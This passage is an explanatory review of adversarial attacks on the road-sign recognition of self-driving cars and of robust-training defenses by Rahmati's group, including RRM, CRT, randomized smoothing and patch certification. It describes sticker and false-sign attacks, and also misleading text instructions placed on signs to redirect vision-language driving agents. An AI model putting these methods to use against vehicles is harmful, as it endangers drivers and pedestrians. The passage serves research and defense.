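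An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. An attacker who wants a false sign to appear has to succeed only once. Suppose there are m such moments, and the attack succeeds at moment j with probability fⱼ. If the moments are independent, the chances are:

- hiding a sign throughout: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ
- making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

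The stickers had a 63.5% success rate against YOLO v2 outdoors. If an attack had that chance of hiding a sign at each of ten independent moments, it would have about a 1% chance (0.635¹⁰) of hiding the sign at all ten. A false sign with the same chance of appearing at each moment would have a more than 99.99% chance of appearing at least once.

The attack's success rate varies with distance. The rebuilt RP2 stickers, tested directly on YOLO v2, hid the sign in nearly all frames beyond 20 meters but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 meters. The average over all distances was 56.8%. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memorization at speeds of 25 to 35 mph, the average fell to 6.6%.

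That figure probably understates the danger of the stickers to a car that brakes by itself, because an attack counts as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it, even too late to stop. According to the stopping distances in the stop-sign preprint, a car at 30 mph needs about 45 feet (14 meters) to stop. At that speed, a car that first detected the sign at 8 meters would show it on the display but still run through the junction. The slow speed of the road tests also favored the cars, because a slower car has more chances to detect the sign. The last 30 meters take about 13 seconds at 5 mph but little more than 2 seconds at 30 mph.

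Memorization can't be the whole reason the attacks failed, because the one car that did not memorize signs was never fooled, and the car that RP2 fooled did memorize them. Wang and colleagues say only that memorization might be a major factor. The attacks' poor transfer to the cars' unknown models is probably at least as important.

One study gives some support to the prediction that false signs are easier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that detectors classify as road signs but most people do not. In their survey, 21% of participants saw the pictures as real signs, compared with 90% for genuine ones. The researchers drove two production cars past such pictures, ten times for each set-up. In 97% of the runs, the cars displayed a 5 km/h speed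 limit or a children-crossing sign that did not exist. The researchers did not try to hide real signs from the same cars, so the study doesn't measure how much easier false signs are.

### From the display to the brakes

Both studies of production cars relied on what the car's screens showed. Tests of how a car acts on its detections have mostly used simulators. In *AdROD* (2026), a study of a defense for detectors, a simulated car approaches a stop sign that carries adversarial patches. The car starts to brake once it has detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. An attacker therefore has to prevent nearly all detections, much as with memorization. One version of the defense had trouble at high speed because too few frames contained the sign for it to start tracking. This is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from tests at 5 mph.

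False signs may also have less effect on how a car drives than on what its dashboard shows. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carry the adversarial patches, and several can work together to fool a passing car. In several tests, the model often detected a stop sign where there were pedestrians, but the vehicle did not stop. The researchers left explaining this for future work.

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which combine camera images with reasoning in words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares how black-box patch attacks affect several of these systems in a simulator. The patches are meant to hide pedestrians at a crosswalk or disturb steering on a highway.

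Because these models can read, an attacker can also try plain text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put misleading written instructions on signs and searched for the wording that worked best. They tested the signs on drone and driving agents and on a real robotic vehicle, and found them more effective than earlier attacks. The text has to be legible to the camera, so the signs can't be disguised as meaningless graffiti, as the stop-sign team had wanted for its stickers.

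## Training models to resist attack: the work of Rahmati's group

At Stony Brook, Rahmati has worked mostly on defenses, often with Pratik Vaishnavi of the same university and with Kevin Eykholt, who moved to IBM after the sticker work. They started from adversarial training, one of the few defenses that later attacks have not broken. The computer attacks the model while training it and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. In symbols, it looks for the model parameters θ that solve

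min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss J the most. The outer part adjusts the model to lower that loss. The usual method for finding δ, projected gradient descent, takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls δ back whenever it exceeds ε. With seven steps, each round of training takes eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

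Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, found adversarial training about seven times slower than ordinary training on average. A company has to repeat it whenever it changes its model. The paper cites the stop-sign attack as an early sign that deployed systems need protection. According to the paper, companies would use a defense only if it reduced accuracy on ordinary images very little, because attacks are rare, and added little computation when averaged over many retrainings.

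### Robust Representation Matching

Rahmati's group trained one model adversarially and passed its resistance on to later ones, a method called robustness transfer. They relied on an argument by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that models use two kinds of pattern in images. Some patterns predict the label well but flip under a tiny perturbation, and others are harder to disturb. Adversarial training pushes a model toward the patterns that are harder to disturb, so a new model might learn them by copying the first model.

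The second-to-last layer of a classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation, and the last layer turns that list into scores for each label. Robust Representation Matching (RRM) starts with an adversarially trained model, the teacher, whose parameters stay fixed. The computer then feeds ordinary images to both the teacher and a new model, the student, and adjusts the student to reduce

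λ·J(S(x), y) + D(g_S(x), g_T(x))

J is the usual classification loss for the student S, and D is the distance between the student's representation and the teacher's. A higher λ favors accuracy on ordinary images over copying the teacher. λ can't be zero, because D doesn't involve the student's last layer, so that layer would learn nothing. Training the student doesn't require computing attacks. The only extra work is one forward pass through the teacher.

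Copying the teacher's final scores would be simpler, and an earlier study had reported some success with it. Vaishnavi and colleagues repeated that experiment and found that the apparent resistance came largely from a scaling factor used in training, which made it hard for the attack to find a useful gradient. When they used the same scaling factor in the attack, the two students classified only 21% and 3% of attacked images correctly, compared with 46% to 47% for students trained with RRM.

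Suppose ordinary training of one model takes 1 unit of compute and adversarial training takes 7. Training five new models adversarially then takes 35 units. With RRM, it takes about 12, 7 for the teacher and 1 for each student. A single new model would take 8 units with RRM instead of 7, so under these assumptions the method saves compute when training two or more models. Using a small teacher reduces the total further.

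The group tested RRM on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 pixel images in ten classes, and on Restricted-ImageNet, which has larger photos in nine broad classes. The table gives results for ResNet50, a common 50-layer network. Training times for RRM do not include the time spent training the teacher.

| Data | Training method | Time | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
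| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 1,808 min | 85.5% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, accelerated | 193 min | 83.7% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | "Free" adversarial training | 58 min | 77.7% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | RRM, ResNet18 teacher | 32 min | 80.3% | 48.7% |
| Restricted-ImageNet | Adversarial training | 254 hours | 95.5% | 84.4% |
| Restricted-ImageNet | RRM, AlexNet teacher | 14 hours | 88.2% | 67.9% |

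On CIFAR-10, RRM was about 1.8 times faster than the next fastest method, "free" adversarial training, which saves time by using each backward pass both to attack the image and to train the model. Including the time to train the teacher, RRM took 92 minutes, longer than free training. With a smaller teacher, VGG11, the total fell to 58 minutes, the same as free training.

On Restricted-ImageNet, the speed-up was about 18 times for ResNet50 (5.4 times with the teacher included) and 12 times for a second network, VGG16. The paper reports that accuracy fell by about 6 points on ordinary images and 12 under attack, but these are averages over both networks. ResNet50 alone lost 7.3 and 16.5 points.

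I think the more serious problem is in the paper's appendix, which gives the teachers' own scores. AlexNet, a much older and simpler network, had 87.7% accuracy on ordinary images and 75.2% under attack. Its ResNet50 student was half a point better on ordinary images and seven points worse under attack. A company that moves to a newer network usually wants higher accuracy, and direct adversarial training provided that here, while RRM mostly didn't. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet18 teacher also beat its student, but VGG11's student resisted attacks better than VGG11 did.

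Transfer also works poorly from a complex teacher to a simple student. An AlexNet student with a ResNet50 teacher reached only 51.7% under attack, compared with 75.2% when AlexNet was adversarially trained directly. This matters less if new models keep getting bigger, but it is a problem for anyone who needs a small model for a car or a phone.

### Certified robustness

A model's measured accuracy under attack depends on which attack the researchers tried, and a stronger attack may lower it. Certified robustness avoids this problem by providing a mathematical guarantee that, for a particular image, no perturbation smaller than a stated size, called the certified radius, can change the model's output.

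One way to get such a guarantee is randomized smoothing. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small perturbation can't shift the vote very far, because the noise already covers most of the same changes. If p₁ is the share of noisy copies that get the correct label and p₂ is the share for the runner-up, the certified radius in the L2 norm is

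R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32. With shares of 99% and 1%, R rises to 0.58. The computer estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, such as 99%.

A model needs special training to classify noisy copies consistently. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) found that three leading methods slowed training by factors of about 5, 21 and 46. Their alternative, Certified Robustness Transfer (CRT), again uses a teacher. CRT adds noise to each image, feeds it to both models and adjusts the student to match the teacher's label probabilities. Matching final outputs suits this task because the certified radius depends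 directly on them. If the teacher usually labels noisy copies correctly and the student agrees with it, the student will have a large radius too.

The group trained a teacher on CIFAR-10 with SmoothMix, the fastest of the three methods, and used it for three newer networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee out to the given radius.

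| Network | Training method | Accuracy, no perturbation | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 0.75 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt29 | SmoothMix | 76.0% | 53.8% | 41.0% | 45.2 |
| ResNeXt29 | CRT | 77.6% | 58.3% | 47.2% | 4.8 |
| DLA | SmoothMix | 77.7% | 57.7% | 45.6% | 35.6 |
| DLA | CRT | 77.3% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 3.5 |
| RegNetX | SmoothMix | 76.5% | 56.4% | 44.5% | 15.4 |
| RegNetX | CRT | 77.9% | 59.4% | 47.3% | 3.4 |

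CRT was about eight times faster on average and cut total training time from 96.21 hours to 11.70. Including the 19 hours spent training the teacher, the overall speed-up was about three times. The students did slightly better than directly trained networks at both radii, which is a stronger result than RRM's. Students also remained robust when each one became the next one's teacher, for three generations.

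On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos with 1,000 classes, the students were again comparable to their teachers, as Vaishnavi and colleagues report. A ResNet18 teacher trained with SmoothMix had an average certified radius of 0.653, and its larger ResNet50 student had 0.661. A ResNet50 trained directly with SmoothMix reached 0.799, so a user who trained the student from the smaller teacher instead would lose most of the benefit of the larger network.

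### New tasks, smaller models and moving agents

RRM and CRT transfer robustness between models that do the same task. Developers also often take a model trained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it on a small one of their own. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2024) examined this practice on 12 tasks in *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness*. Pre-training could improve accuracy under attack, but they attributed the gain to higher accuracy on ordinary images, not to robustness carried over from the first task. A model can't be robustly right about an image it already gets wrong without an attack, so better general accuracy also raises accuracy under attack.

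This fits later work on fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi (2025) note in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* that high robustness still requires adversarial training during fine-tuning, which can take up to ten times as long as standard training. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* reports that robust fine-tuning of an ordinary pretrained model sometimes performed poorly, even with small perturbations.

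In the group's 2022 workshop paper, *On the Feasibility of Compressing Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Vaishnavi, Krish and colleagues studied whether a small model can keep the guarantees of a large one. They gave preliminary findings on whether the usual teacher-student method is enough and how to improve it. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) addresses the same problem by making compression part of the training.

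Rahmati has also kept working on attacks. In *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Krish and Rahmati (2025) studied agents that learn by trial and error to control simulated robots. Earlier attacks altered the agent's observations at scattered critical moments, so the attacker had to be able to step in at any time. Krish and Rahmati limited the attack to one short, unbroken window and still degraded performance drastically, about as much as the scattered attacks did.

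### Why these guarantees don't cover stickers

The RRM paper begins its argument with physical attacks, but its threat model allows only imperceptible changes, and the CRT paper covers only perturbations with a small L2 norm. Neither paper tests stickers. The small sticker in the earlier example had an L2 norm of 2,000 with pixel values from 0 to 255, which is about 7.8 on the 0-to-1 scale that certification papers use. That is more than ten times the largest radius in the CRT table. The invisible change in the same example has a norm of only about 0.43 on the same scale.

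A model might still resist attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested this in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They trained road-sign classifiers with adversarial training and randomized smoothing, then digitally added stickers to 40 images of stop signs. Most versions of adversarial training did little better than no defense, and the best classified fewer than half the signs correctly under stronger attacks. Randomized smoothing classified slightly more than 60% correctly, nearly 40 percentage points below its accuracy on clean signs.

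The same models resisted small, spread-out perturbations much better. Wu and colleagues therefore concluded that the training had prepared the models for the wrong attack. They replaced it with adversarial training on rectangles, in which the attacker may put almost anything inside a rectangle of fixed size and place it anywhere in the image. Models trained this way resisted both the stop-sign stickers and adversarial eyeglasses much better. However, the method does not guarantee resistance, and the tests were digital, so they left out printing and changes of viewpoint.

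### Defenses against patches

Certified patch defenses are designed for attackers who can change only a limited area of an image but can change that area in any way. PatchCleanser, one of the best known, covers parts of the image with masks that are large enough, and overlap enough, that at least one completely hides any patch of the allowed size.

The computer classifies the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label, which must be the label the classifier gives when the patch is hidden. If some disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. When the first mask already hides the patch, a second mask shouldn't change the label, so the computer returns a minority label if it stays the same under every second mask. If none does, it returns the majority label.

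The guarantee requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. PatchCleanser then rejects any wrong dissenting label, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

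Images of road signs are much harder to certify. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to two ordinarily trained classifiers of German road signs and could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. They retrained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of the defense's own masks, with extra weight on the center. This raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

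That is a big improvement, but the guarantee covers only one square patch on 2.4% of the image. It wouldn't apply to the abstract stickers on the stop sign, which were several separate blocks, even if each block were small enough. Saxena and colleagues also used only digital patches. Speed is another problem for a car, since their defense can need up to 666 classifications of a single image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masking and certified up to 13.4 percentage points more images than PatchCleanser on general image collections, but the defender must know the patch's size in advance. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends patch guarantees to classifiers that give an image several labels. This is closer to what a street scene requires, but these classifiers don't locate objects as detectors do.

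### Robust training in 2025 and 2026

Guaranteeing resistance to small perturbations still lowers a model's accuracy. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained certified models to match the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained teacher, a method similar to RRM. The results improved on earlier certified training for the same kind of network. If an attacker may change each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 2 out of 255, the new models classify 81.6% of clean images correctly and have a certified accuracy of 64.4%. With a limit of 8 out of 255, the figures fall to 55.2% and 35.1%.

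The teacher for the larger limit classified 78.2% of clean images correctly and 41.6% under attack, but a verification program could not certify any of the 500 images tried. The teacher was therefore more accurate than the student on both clean and attacked images, but its user would have no proof that it could withstand a stronger attack. In De Palma's experiments, the student lost 23 points of accuracy on clean images in exchange for that proof, so it did not meet the first condition Rahmati's group set in 2022.

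The group had become pessimistic about the field by 2024. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), including Rahmati as the last of four authors, wrote that work on defenses had stalled and that adversarial training was still the simplest method that measurably helped. They blamed this partly on researchers' habit of giving attackers direct access to the model and relying on the model alone to withstand every attack.
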